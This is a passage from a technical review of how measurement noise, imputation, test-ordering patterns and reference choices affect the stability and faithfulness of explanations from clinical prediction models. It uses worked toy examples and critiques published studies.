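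A finer time grid does not by itself make slopes less noisy. Between two readings five minutes apart, independent errors of 4 mmHg would produce a slope noise of 68 mmHg per hour. A correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring errors would reduce this to about 21 mmHg per hour, still far larger than any trend a doctor would care about. A constant error, such as one from a sensor fixed at the wrong height, does not affect the slope. But if the sensor slips 10 cm between two hourly readings, it adds a false rise of 7 mmHg per hour.

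### When the explanation jumps and the prediction doesn't

In a linear model, a small measurement error changes the shares only slightly. But many clinical models contain thresholds, and in those models a tiny error can replace one explanation with another.

As an example, a small decision tree predicts risk from lactate, mean blood pressure and creatinine. If lactate is 2.0 or more, the predicted risk is 31% when mean blood pressure is below 70 mmHg and 10% otherwise. If lactate is under 2.0, the risk is 30% when creatinine is above 120 µmol/L and 5% otherwise. The patient has a pressure of 66 and a creatinine of 140. The reference patient for the Shapley values has the averages from the toy model (lactate 1.5, pressure 78, creatinine 100), which give a risk of 5%.

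| | Lactate reads 2.05 | Lactate reads 1.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 31% | 30% |
| Creatinine's share | 12.5 points | 25 points |
| Blood pressure's share | 10.5 points | 0 |
| Lactate's share | 3 points | 0 |

A lactate difference of 0.1, well within the noise, changes the prediction by one point and removes blood pressure from the explanation. Each column is calculated correctly for its input. In the left column, creatinine has the largest share even though the tree never uses it for this patient at a lactate of 2.05. This happens because, in some orderings, the Shapley calculation sets creatinine to the patient's value while lactate is still at the reference value of 1.5.

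How much noise changes an explanation depends on the method as well as the model. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two organ scores, with 1.01 for the kidneys and 1.00 for the circulation. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attribute 1.01 to the kidneys and nothing to the circulation. If noise raises the circulation score to 1.02, the output rises by only 0.01, but integrated gradients now attribute all of it to the circulation. With the same baseline, Shapley values change from 0.51 for the kidneys and 0.50 for the circulation to about 0.51 and 0.52. The top-ranked organ still changes, but a reader who sees the values can tell that the two were nearly tied.

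Plain gradients can also change a lot without any threshold. On a standard S-shaped risk curve, a reading that raises the risk from 95% to 99% cuts every gradient by about 80% because the curve flattens, even though the clinical message hardly changes.

When a time-series model responds mainly to change, errors shared by neighbouring readings mostly cancel in the prediction but remain at full size in an explanation that gives each time step its own number. This happens because the model has large weights of opposite sign on neighbouring readings. For example, its score might include −1.0 times the current pressure and +0.9 times the previous one. If the pressure sensor has slipped and both readings are 7 mmHg too high, the current reading's contribution falls by 7 points and the previous reading's rises by 6.3, so the score falls by only 0.7.

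### Noise in the training data moves credit to other readings

Staff often count a patient's breathing rate by eye, whereas a monitor counts the pulse. Suppose that only the true breathing rate $X_1$ affects some outcome, which rises by one unit for each unit of $X_1$. The pulse $X_2$ has no effect of its own, but it tends to be fast when breathing is fast. Both are scaled to have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose also that the database records the pulse exactly but the breathing rate with a random error of variance 0.36.

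Linear regression picks the weights that leave no correlation between the remaining error and either recorded input. The recorded breathing rate has variance 1.36, so the two conditions are

$$1.36\,b_1+0.8\,b_2=1,\qquad 0.8\,b_1+b_2=0.8$$

and the solution is $b_1=0.5$ and $b_2=0.4$. The pulse does nothing and gets almost as much weight as the breathing rate, which does everything. For a correlation $\rho$ and an error variance $\sigma^2$, the same algebra gives

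$$b_1=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2},\qquad b_2=\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2}$$

Without measurement error, $b_2$ is correctly zero. With an error variance of 1, the weights become 0.26 and 0.59, and the irrelevant reading gets the larger one.

The regression is working correctly. The pulse carries information about the true breathing rate that the inaccurate count has lost, so using both inputs explains 82% of the variance in $X_1$, compared with 74% for the recorded breathing rate alone. Collecting data from more patients wouldn't help, because the weights converge to 0.5 and 0.4 as the sample grows.

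An attribution for this model passes most of the checks that a developer would run. It is faithful, since the model does use the pulse, and deleting the pulse shifts the output by the amount shown in the chart. Attributions from models retrained on enough data would agree with it. It is also more stable than the correct explanation would be. Counting the breaths again changes breathing's share by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, whereas with the correct weight of 1 the change would be 0.6. But the attribution is wrong about the patient, because someone whose pulse is fast for an unrelated reason is assigned extra risk that she doesn't have. A drug that slowed her pulse by one unit would lower her score by 0.4 without changing her outcome.

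However, we can't infer measurement error from a suspicious share of importance, because importance also spreads to correlated readings when the data are perfect. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, built artificial data in which one input fully determined the answer and a second, irrelevant input had a correlation of 0.9 with it. A single decision tree and a random forest, which combines many trees, both classified the data perfectly, but the tree gave the irrelevant input no importance and the forest gave it 0.39 of the total. A likely reason is that forests often consider only some of the inputs at each split, so a tree may use the irrelevant input when the other isn't available. Adding columns of random numbers can also change an explanation. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep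 Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, added up to 4,000 of them to a cell-biology data set, and the ranking of the real inputs drifted from the original but usually stayed broadly similar.

### Altering diagnosis codes on purpose

In *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025) tested how noise in training data changes a model's results. They used the real records of 6,794 people aged 55 or over, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia, and predicted dementia from groups of earlier diagnosis codes. They then altered between 5% and 30% of the codes, fitted three types of model to the altered data, and compared the results with those from the original records. The inputs were yes-or-no codes rather than series of measurements, so the study applies to laboratory trends only by analogy.

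Accuracy fell as noise rose, for every model and every way of altering the codes, but the effect on the weights was larger. In logistic regression with random flips, the ten largest weights all shrank at the 5% noise level, though by very different amounts. The weight of the code group that had ranked first fell from 0.98 to 0.37. The weight of the group that had ranked fifth fell only from 0.75 to 0.64 and became the largest of the ten. The weight for tuberculosis, originally fourth, fell from 0.83 to 0.05.

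Khademi and colleagues conclude that even small amounts of noise can hide important risk factors, but 5% noise is a lot for rare diagnoses. If 5% of people have a code, flipping 5% of all entries at random keeps 95% of the true positives (4.75% of the population) and adds false positives for 5% of everyone else (also 4.75%). Half of the recorded positives are then false, and the apparent difference in dementia risk between people with and without the code shrinks by half. The share of recorded positives that are false would be 84% for a diagnosis that 1% of people have, and 5% for one that half the population has.

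So the new ranking may largely reflect how common each diagnosis is. That would explain why the tuberculosis weight fell nearly to zero, and it suggests that the group that rose to the top is a common one. The experiment probably exaggerates the damage for rare codes, because real coding errors are unlikely to give one person in twenty a false history of tuberculosis. In general, though, the same nominal error rate removes nearly all the weight from some inputs and very little from others, so the order of importance depends partly on how strongly noise affects each input.

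### When measurement differs between training and use

A model trained on noisy readings can still predict well. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, point out that random error in an input shrinks its weight, but the predictions remain valid as long as the readings in use are about as noisy as those in training. In the breathing example, 0.5 and 0.4 are the best weights for patients whose breathing rate staff count by eye, as they did for the training data, but the model can predict poorly if staff measure the rate differently.

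They simulated that change with a million patients per data set, one predictor, and a model that was correct for the original measurement. They measured how well the model separated high-risk from low-risk patients by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Across 27 combinations of random error, constant shift and stretched scale, this area ranged from 0.74, its value without any mismatch, down to 0.58. The ratio of observed to predicted outcomes, which should be 1, ranged from 0.89 to 1.19. Random error caused most of the drop in the area under the curve. A constant shift barely changed the area but made the average prediction wrong.

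Luijken and colleagues studied only predictions, but for a linear model the effect on explanations follows directly. A constant shift of $b$ in one reading adds $w\,b$ to that reading's share for every patient. Every score changes by the same amount, so the order of the patients and the area under the curve stay the same. A hospital that monitors only how well its model separates patients therefore wouldn't notice that every explanation is off by $w\,b$.

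In their practical example, a diabetes model validated with measured body mass index is then used with self-reported weight and height. Realistic misreporting hardly affected how well the model separated people, but it did distort the average risk, by a factor of about 1.5 in extreme cases. Since the average risk was around 1%, they thought clinical decisions were unlikely to change. That is reasonable for the prediction, but the share credited to body mass index would be a greater concern, because a patient may read it as a statement about her weight.

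A bias that is the same everywhere does no damage to an attribution. If every reading is too high by $b$, in the reference data as well as at the bedside, the share is

$$w\,\bigl[(x+b)-(E[x]+b)\bigr]=w\,(x-E[x])$$

and the error cancels. It stays when it differs between groups or devices. Suppose a model takes off 2 points for each percentage point of oxygen saturation, and an oximeter reads 1.5 percentage points higher in dark skin than in light skin. At the same true saturation, the patient with dark skin gets 3 points less risk from oxygen than the patient with light skin. Her explanation would look the same tomorrow with the same device, so a test of stability would pass it.

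Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2023) found a much more alarming result in *Everything is Varied*, where they added noise only when the models were used. They trained seven standard types of model to detect covid-19 from the routine blood tests of 1,422 emergency patients at two Italian hospitals. Each model then classified patients it had not seen, once from the recorded results and once after random changes meant to match analytical and within-subject biological variation. All seven did significantly worse on the changed results. The best area under the curve fell from 0.87 to 0.69, and the best accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, below the 53% that calling every patient positive would have scored.

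That is a very large drop for errors of mostly 3% to 15%, and part of the reason may be that the noise was the wrong size. The printed formula uses the standard deviation of each result (its coefficient of variation times its value) where it should use the variance. If the code follows the formula, a calcium result of 2.20 had an error of about 0.28 instead of about 0.08. The calcium values of all the patients in the study had a standard deviation of only 0.17, so the noise would have made the test almost useless. For tests with large numerical values, such as the enzyme LDH at around 330, the same mistake makes the noise too small. Campagner and colleagues did check that the noise left the overall distribution of four tests statistically unchanged, but calcium was not among them.

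In a follow-up experiment, they trained models on noisy copies of each patient's results, and the best area under the curve on noisy data recovered to 0.86. The noisy results evidently still contained the information needed for the diagnosis, but the original models relied on the wrong part of it when the data were noisy. Presumably the retrained models put more weight on the tests that the noise affected least, as the regression above did with the pulse. If so, their explanations changed considerably while their accuracy hardly did, but the study didn't examine attributions.

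### Values that nobody measured

Explanation methods handle values filled in by software the same way as measured ones, so the filling rule can change the chart. Suppose nobody has measured the toy patient's lactate. If the software inserts the population average of 1.5, lactate's share is zero, and lactate looks unremarkable on the chart. If the software inserts a normal value of 1.0 from a table, the share is −5. The chart then shows the unmeasured lactate as the only reassuring finding, and the score is 5 points lower than with the average.

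Carrying the last value forward distorts trends instead. When the result of 1.8 arrives at 10:00, the whole fall of 0.5 since 06:00 appears in one five-minute step. A model that computes slopes from neighbouring cells gets a fall of 6 mmol/L per hour, although the average over those four hours was 0.125.

A more careful approach estimates the missing value from the patient's other readings. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a system in which a separate neural network fills in whichever of 39 laboratory values are missing before the prediction model uses the record. This should give better values than a population average, but it makes the attribution harder to interpret. In the toy model, a filling rule might estimate lactate as 1.5 plus 0.05 for every mmHg by which mean pressure is below 78. At a pressure of 66 mmHg, it inserts a lactate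 of 2.1. The chart now shows 6 points for blood pressure and 6 for lactate, as if two independent measurements agreed, but all 12 points come from the pressure sensor. An error of 4 mmHg in that sensor moves both shares by 2 points in the same direction, so the score is off by 4 points instead of 2.

The explanation is still true of the prediction model, whose input did include a lactate of 2.1. If the two programs were explained together, lactate would disappear from the chart and blood pressure would have 12 points. The explanation a clinician gets depends on whether the developer treated one program or both as "the model", and the chart usually doesn't show which.

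### The order as evidence

The existence and timing of a result can carry information apart from its value, as with INR in Hyland and colleagues' model. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured this information for 272 common laboratory tests, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They examined how well each test predicted three-year survival after adjusting for age, sex and race.

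For 233 of the 272 tests, survival was related to whether a doctor had ordered the test, whatever the result. In most cases, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The exceptions included cholesterol and other routine check-up tests. The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the weekday and the gap since the previous test of the same kind). Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the 174 tests where either improved the prediction.

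Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test ordered around 4 am, 85.4% survived three years, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count from a 4 pm test. A normal result can accompany a worse outlook than an abnormal one because doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who are well. Whether the patient was in hospital or an outpatient explained only part of the pattern.

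The models in this study were deliberately simple, using one type of test at a time, and predicting survival over three years is very different from predicting deterioration in the next eight hours. In intensive care, where staff take many samples on a fixed schedule, the hour of a test is probably less informative. Agniel and colleagues also note that some substances follow a daily rhythm, so the time of day can reflect biology as well as hospital routine. They object to calling ordering patterns noise because the patterns help prediction. That seems right for prediction, but the same patterns make an explanation harder to interpret.

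A model can receive information about which tests clinicians ordered even if its developers never give it time stamps. A column that marks filled-in values reveals which tests took place, as does a long run of identical values or a value exactly equal to the population average. The cancer study found that its prediction model still had partial access to information about the measurement pattern after missing values were filled in.

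The average patient in the formula for Shapley values also depends on these decisions. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale of general health) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). A data set restricted to patients with many laboratory results therefore overrepresents the sick, and its average lactate is likely to be higher than the whole ward's. If the average among frequently tested patients is 2.0 instead of 1.5, the toy patient's lactate share drops from 8 points to 3, even though her blood and the model's weights are unchanged. Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) saw a similar effect in artificial data in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*. Shapley values appeared to shrink when two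 inputs were correlated, but the difference nearly disappeared once they used the same reference data for both models.

Suppose a doctor thinks the toy patient looks worse and orders a lactate test. The model has learned that a fresh lactate result at an unusual hour goes with deterioration, so the score rises by a few points as soon as the result is in the record, even if the value is no higher than before. The chart attributes the rise to lactate. This looks to the doctor like independent support for her suspicion, but the score rose because her suspicion led her to order the test. If she ordered a second lactate test to make sure, the score would rise again.

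## How stable and faithful have explanations proved in experiments?

Toy models show how noise can affect an explanation, but not how often it does so in models trained on real data. To find out, researchers vary one thing at a time, such as the readings, the moment of prediction or the training run, and measure how much the explanation changes. They test faithfulness separately, usually by deleting inputs.

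### Adding noise to the readings

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, express stability as a single number, the Explanation Reliability Index. They add random noise to an input many times, compute an explanation each time, and take the average distance $\Delta$ between these explanations and the original one. The index is

$$\mathrm{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

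so it equals 1 if the explanation never changes and approaches 0 as the changes grow. They use the same formula for other kinds of change, such as a duplicated input, a later stage of the same training run, or the next time step.

The index depends on how distance is defined. In the toy model, the second lactate sample changed the shares of creatinine, blood pressure and lactate from (4, 6, 8) to (4, 6, 3). The ordinary distance is 5 points, which gives an index of 0.17. If the developer divided all the shares by 100, the distance would be 0.05 and the index 0.95 for the same chart. Cosine distance, which compares only the proportions, gives an index of 0.91 on either scale, even though blood pressure has replaced lactate as the top-ranked reading. Sengupta and colleagues found that the choice of distance hardly affected which methods did best, but a hospital setting a minimum acceptable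 index would have to fix both the distance measure and the scale of the shares.

Two of the data sets, EEG recordings of brain activity and readings from activity sensors, resemble clinical signals. For integrated gradients, the published average change under noise is 0.997 on both, which corresponds to an index of 0.50. For SHAP, the index is 0.51 on the EEG data and 0.57 on the activity data. Between neighbouring time steps, both methods have an index of at least 0.97 on both data sets.

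There are reasons to doubt these numbers. One of the published average distances is negative, which is impossible. Random attributions apparently changed less between time steps than integrated gradients or SHAP did. Sengupta and colleagues also list integrated gradients among the methods with high reliability, which is inconsistent with an index of 0.50. Perhaps some of the published values are the index itself rather than the distance, in which case 0.997 would mean almost perfect stability. MCIR, the method with the best results, has a distance of exactly zero in every test, but this is a result of how Sengupta and colleagues constructed it, not an experimental finding.

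The noise was also unlike real measurement error. It was independent across inputs and had the same spread everywhere, whereas a blink or a loose electrode disturbs several EEG channels at once for many samples in a row.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a high index doesn't make an explanation useful. In one comparison, a constant explanation scored a perfect 1.00 for stability over time but was useless for choosing the inputs of a second, simpler model. An attribution based on gradients scored 0.21, but the second model explained 87% of the variance when it used the inputs that this attribution ranked highest.

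Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, added noise to four public health data sets, which contain one row per person rather than a time series. They explained the predictions of a random forest with SHAP and two other methods. LIME creates random variations of a patient's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Anchors looks for a short rule, such as "glucose above 11 and age above 50", that almost guarantees the same prediction. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for every input:

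| Data set | Change in SHAP | Change in LIME | Change in Anchors rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section survey | 0.0002 | 0.048 | 0.39 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.0132 | 0.043 | 0.54 |
| Breast cancer | 0.0078 | 0.042 | 0.72 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.067 | 0.33 |

For SHAP and LIME, the table shows the sum of the changes in all the shares, so 0.01 is one percentage point of predicted probability. For Anchors, 0 means all of the rule's conditions stayed and 1 means none did.

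SHAP looks very stable here partly because its explanations could hardly have changed on two of the data sets. The caesarean and early diabetes data consist largely of coded answers, such as 0 for no and 1 for yes. A decision tree splits such an input at 0.5, and noise of 0.01 can't move a 0 or a 1 past that threshold. On the two data sets with continuous measurements, SHAP's explanations changed tens of times as much.

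The Anchors rules for breast cancer had about two conditions each, and a tiny amount of noise usually replaced at least one of them. Replacing one of two conditions gives a change of 0.67, because the old and new rules share one condition out of three, and the average change was 0.72. Some of this change may not come from the noise, since Anchors and LIME both sample randomly and can give different answers for identical data. Running them twice without noise would show how much comes from sampling.

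The noise of 0.01 did not match real measurement error either. It would be about 0.01% of a creatinine of 88 µmol/L, far below the variation of any laboratory. In the breast cancer data, unless the researchers rescaled the inputs, it is negligible for the area of a cell nucleus, which is in the hundreds, but substantial for its smoothness, which averages about 0.1. Qureshi and colleagues state that their test does not show stability under clinically meaningful variation. Their results also show that explanations can be stable without being useful. The most stable ones on the breast cancer data came from TabNet, a neural network that classified only 43% of the patients correctly.

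In an earlier paper, *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) changed the position of the readings instead of their values. They placed short series, including electrocardiograms (ECGs), at the start, middle or end of a larger frame of random noise. An explanation should rank the parts of an ECG in the same order wherever the ECG sits in the frame. To measure agreement between the rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For integrated gradients on the ECGs, tau was 0.95 with an LSTM (a network that reads a series step by step), 0.32 with a transformer and 0.13 with a convolutional network.

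The LSTM's explanations were stable mainly because they assigned most of the importance to the last time steps, whatever the data. Their top-ranked cells covered only about 26% of the real ECG. A random ranking would have covered about 15%, since the ECG filled about that share of the frame. By contrast, when applied to the transformer, a method that removes one input at a time found about 80% of the ECG, but its importance rankings were almost unrelated from one position to the next (tau = 0.02).

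### Five minutes later

An explanation that changes completely from one reading to the next is of little use to a doctor unless the patient has changed too. Yadav and Subbian tested the stability of 14 explanation methods on their 231-variable model of circulatory failure. They compared two consecutive steps, five minutes apart, when the patient was already in circulatory failure and should have changed little. Nine of the methods give a separate map of shares for each prediction, and these maps changed markedly between the two steps.

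The study covers only two patients, chosen because they had complete seven-day records and more than one episode of circulatory failure. The researchers judged the maps by eye rather than with a distance measure. The result shows that such changes can occur in a model that predicts well, but not how often or how large they usually are.

Some of the change may come from comparing the maps cell by cell. Yadav and Subbian found that gradient and Shapley methods gave most of the credit to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones. Suppose all the credit goes to the 10:00 lactate cell at 10:00 and to the 10:05 lactate cell at 10:05. The two maps then have no important cells in common, even though both credit only lactate. Adding up each variable's credit over time before comparing the maps would show whether credit had moved between variables or only between time steps.

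Yadav and Subbian also found that methods that remove or shuffle inputs sometimes assigned importance to readings taken after the prediction. This looks more like a technical fault than instability. They designed their model so that later readings cannot affect earlier predictions, so the importance of those readings should be exactly zero. A nonzero value probably means there is an error in the model's code or in the way the explanation software handles the series.

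They recommend learned masks instead. A mask assigns each cell a number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 (hide) and 1 (keep), and software replaces hidden cells with something uninformative, such as a local average. It then adjusts the mask to minimise roughly

$$\text{change in prediction}+\lambda_1\sum_{t,i}m_{t,i}+\lambda_2\sum_{t,i}|m_{t+1,i}-m_{t,i}|$$

The first term keeps the cells needed for the prediction, the second hides as many of the others as possible, and the third penalises jumps over time. In both patients, the two mask methods tested gave smoother maps than the alternatives, with scores that rose as circulatory failure approached. FIT, a method designed for time series, gave scores that changed abruptly, and the attention-based model RETAIN gave high scores mainly after the failure had begun.

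The smoothness of the masks is weak evidence in their favour, because at least one of the two methods, DynaMask, optimises for smoothness. With a large enough $\lambda_2$, it would produce a smooth map for any model, including one whose output really does jump. The mask methods also produced one map for the whole stay, so they were not put through the same test of two consecutive predictions. A doctor at the bedside doesn't have data from the rest of the stay, and Yadav and Subbian present their work as a tool for developers rather than for bedside decisions.

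### Training the model again

Neural networks start from random weights, so two training runs on the same data give different models. *When Attention Fails* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) reports training an LSTM with attention 1,000 times from different starting weights, to predict death and to classify patients by severity. For the same patient, the attention weights differed significantly between models, and high weights did not consistently fall on the same variables at the same times.

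Carried-forward values are one possible reason for the disagreement among the 1,000 models. When a lactate result is repeated across several time steps, a network can read it from any of them and make the same prediction, so one training run may put the weight on the step at 06:00 and another on the step at 09:55. An LSTM also carries information forward internally, so attention to a late time step can draw on much earlier readings. These differences would be harmless if the chart showed only the variable's name, but a chart that highlights particular times would differ for no medical reason. Part of the disagreement would also be unsurprising if some of the models predicted less accurately than others.

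Other results are more encouraging. In *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs*, Cifci, Öney and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions and computed SHAP values with five random seeds and two sizes of reference sample. The input rankings were almost the same each time, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and the average importance of each of the top fifteen inputs varied by less than 3.5%.

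The random seeds in this check affected the explanation software, while the trained model apparently stayed the same. The check therefore shows that the calculation is repeatable, but not that the explanations would stay the same if the model were retrained. The rankings were also averaged over many patients, which hides instability in individual explanations. If random error changed an input's share by 50% in each patient, its average over 10,000 patients would change by only about 0.5%.

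The check did not include noise in the readings either. This model may be particularly sensitive to such noise because two of its three most important inputs describe how sodium and creatinine change over time, and slopes amplify measurement noise. Cifci and colleagues nevertheless conclude that stable SHAP patterns can support the review of individual patients, which goes further than their evidence.

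Changing the type of model can alter the explanation more than repeating the calculation does. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) describes a comparison by Stenwig and colleagues of several models that predict death in intensive care. The models predicted well, but the importance of individual inputs differed considerably between them and in several cases contradicted medical theory. Wang and colleagues also note that data are lacking on whether SHAP explanations for lung complications after surgery are stable across hospitals.

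### Deleting the inputs that matter

Nobody knows which readings a complex model uses for a given patient, so tests of faithfulness on real records have no known correct answer to check against. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by using artificial data in an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generated series of 50 variables over 50 time steps and marked the two classes by raising or lowering the values in a known set of cells. They trained several kinds of network, kept those with an accuracy above 95%, and checked whether ten common explanation methods found the marked cells.

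Most methods found the right times but not the right variables. When one variable mattered at a certain time, the methods tended to highlight almost all the others at that time too. On a clinical chart, they would highlight the right hour but include vital signs that had nothing to do with the prediction. The type of network affected the results more than the explanation method did. For LSTMs, the deletion test showed no clear difference between real explanations and random ones.

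Ismail and colleagues propose a two-step correction. It first hides each time step in turn and records how much the whole attribution changes. For the time steps with a large effect, it then hides each variable in turn and records the change again. The final importance of a variable at a given time step is the product of the two results. The correction substantially improved the maps on the artificial data, but it requires many extra calculations.

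Their results also raise doubts about deletion tests. They replaced deleted cells with fresh draws from the original distribution, so the altered series still looked like the training data. Even so, the methods whose top-ranked cells caused the steepest fall in accuracy when deleted usually matched the marked cells worst. The marked cells are not always the ones a model uses, since a model can ignore some of them and still be accurate. But when a method highlights cells that contain no information about the class, it is probably wrong about which cells an accurate model uses.

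Subject to this caution, the deletion tests by Fan and colleagues are the most useful evidence from real hospital records. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. They used three types of network for each task, giving nine pairs of model and task. They explained predictions for about 1,000 randomly selected samples per task and scored each explanation method by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, so a high score requires good results on both.

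They compared six methods with a random ranking of the inputs. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside a network with its activity for a reference input. GIM adapts gradients to networks with attention, and gradient-weighted attention, which works only on such networks, was tested on six pairs. The last column of the table gives the probability of winning at least that often by luck, if every comparison were an independent coin toss:

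| Method | Pairs in which it beat random | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 0.2% |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 0.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 1.6% |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 9% |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 25% |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 25% |

LIME and DeepLIFT each beat random attributions in six of the nine pairs and did worse in the other three, which is not much evidence that either method works on these data. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the nine pairs share patients and tasks, and a count of wins does not show how large each win was.

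Gradient-weighted attention beat integrated gradients in four of six pairs. At least four wins would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the two methods may well be equally faithful. The practical difference is that gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster. It lost some of its advantage with the transformer that predicted length of stay, but that model was right only 24% of the time, compared with about 58% for the other two.

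The study by Qureshi and colleagues gives some support to LIME's weak result. On the retinopathy data, LIME's linear model predicted the same class as the random forest, which it is meant to imitate, for only 54% of patients. LIME and SHAP also ranked the most important inputs very differently for the same forest, with an average correlation of 0.08. Fan and colleagues gave LIME only 200 random variations per patient, and a larger number might have helped.

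They advise against both LIME and SHAP for deep clinical models, partly because of the computing time. Explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take an estimated 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with SHAP, or about 2 and 8 seconds per patient. The total time is a real obstacle to studying a whole population, but a ward that needs an explanation only when an alarm sounds could wait 8 seconds. For that use, SHAP's consistently better results than random matter more than its speed.

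### Why attention did well in one study and badly in another

Attention weights were inconsistent across the 1,000 LSTMs, whereas gradient-weighted attention was among the most faithful methods on MIMIC-IV. These findings are compatible because the studies used attention differently and tested different properties.

Yadav and Subbian examined the attention weights themselves. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to that weight. This removes large weights that don't affect the prediction. Suppose a network gives a weight of 0.6 to a blood pressure reading and 0.2 to a lactate reading. If their gradients are 0 and 2, the products are 0 and 0.4, so lactate now ranks above blood pressure.

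Fan and colleagues tested faithfulness, whereas Yadav and Subbian tested consistency across retraining. Even a perfectly faithful method gives different explanations for models that rely on different readings, so its explanations can pass the deletion test for each of 1,000 models and still vary widely between them.

These two studies do not show whether gradient-weighted attention would also be more consistent across retraining. It might be if much of the variation came from attention weights that had no effect on the output. If the models had learned to use different readings, gradient weighting would not remove the disagreement, and it should not. Applying gradient-weighted attention to a large set of equally accurate retrained models would settle the question.

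### Written rationales from language models

A language model can read a series of glucose values and write, for example, "The risk is high because glucose has fallen from 7 to 4 in the past hour." This explanation gives no numerical shares, and none of the experiments above tested this kind.

A written explanation can quote the readings correctly and still be unfaithful. It may cite the fall in glucose when the prediction depended on something else, such as a note in the record that a doctor suspected low glucose. A test of faithfulness would change one piece of information at a time. If replacing the fall with a flat line leaves the predicted risk unchanged, the stated reason was probably not the real one. If deleting the note changes the risk, the explanation left out something important.

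Language models often generate text partly at random, so two runs on identical glucose values can produce different rationales. To test stability, researchers would have to compare how often the stated reason changes between identical runs with how often it changes when they add noise of a realistic size. They would also have to distinguish a new reason from a new wording, since "glucose is dropping quickly" and "the recent trend is steeply downward" mean the same thing.

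### Repeated measurements of the same patient

None of these experiments compared explanations based on two real measurements of the same patient in the same condition. The noise was artificial, and the comparison of readings five minutes apart mixed noise with any real change in the patient. The covid-19 study by Campagner and colleagues used more realistic noise, although the size of that noise may have been wrong. It measured only the effect on predictions.

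The missing experiment would not be difficult. A nurse could fill two tubes from one blood draw, the laboratory could analyse both, and the same trained model could produce a prediction and an explanation from each set of results. Any difference would come from handling and analysis, because the patient and the model are the same. A second draw ten minutes later would add short-term biological variation, though in an unstable patient it could also reflect a real change in condition.

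The main result would be how often the top-ranked reading changed while the alarm stayed the same. This happened in about a quarter of repeats in the toy model. If the rate were the same in patients, a study of 200 of them would estimate it with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Some hospitals may already have suitable data, because intensive-care staff often measure potassium or glucose on a blood gas analyser shortly before or after the central laboratory does. These paired measurements would also reflect differences between the two methods, which matter in practice but are not random noise.

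Repeating a measurement on the same device would not reveal a bias, such as an oximeter's error in patients with dark skin. To detect that error, researchers would have to replace the oximeter reading with the oxygen saturation from an arterial sample taken at the same moment, then recompute the explanation. Martin and colleagues collected such paired measurements but used them to test the devices, not a model's explanations.

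## Can the reason given for a treatment be right for one patient?

A repeat measurement would show whether an explanation is stable, but not whether it compares the patient with the right people. Suppose a woman's creatinine is usually 60 µmol/L and is now 90, the average in the model's training data. As with the elderly patient in the first section, a linear attribution gives creatinine a share of zero. But her creatinine has risen by half, which meets a common definition of acute kidney injury if the rise happened within a week. If a man's creatinine has been 120 for years, the attribution gives it a share of +3 points at the toy model's weight of 0.1, although his kidneys have not changed.

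### Compared with whom?

How misleading the population average is depends on how much people differ from one another. Laboratory scientists express this with the index of individuality, which divides the spread of one person's results by the spread of usual levels between people:

$$\mathrm{II}=\frac{\sqrt{CV_A^2+CV_I^2}}{CV_G}$$

The numerator is the same combined spread as in the reference change value, about 5% for creatinine, and $CV_G$ is the variation between people. If usual levels vary by 20% between people (an illustrative figure), the index is 0.25. The population's 95% range is then 54 to 126 µmol/L, while this woman's own range is 54 to 66. Her creatinine could double without leaving the population range. A common rule of thumb is that population ranges are a poor guide to changes in one person when the index is below 0.6 and a good guide when it is above 1.4.

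The index also shows how quickly a patient's own history should replace the population average $\mu$. With $n$ earlier results that average $\bar x$, the best estimate of her usual level is roughly

$$B\,\bar x+(1-B)\,\mu,\qquad B=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{II}^2/n}$$

With an index of 0.25, a single earlier result of 60 gets 94% of the weight, and the estimate is 62. With an index of 1, that result would get half the weight, and the estimate would be 75.

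Many patients arrive without an earlier result, so some researchers use the lowest value from the hospital stay as the baseline. The lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. With five independent results and a spread of 5%, the lowest is on average about 6% below the true level, which would make the rise from 60 to 90 look like 59% instead of 50%.

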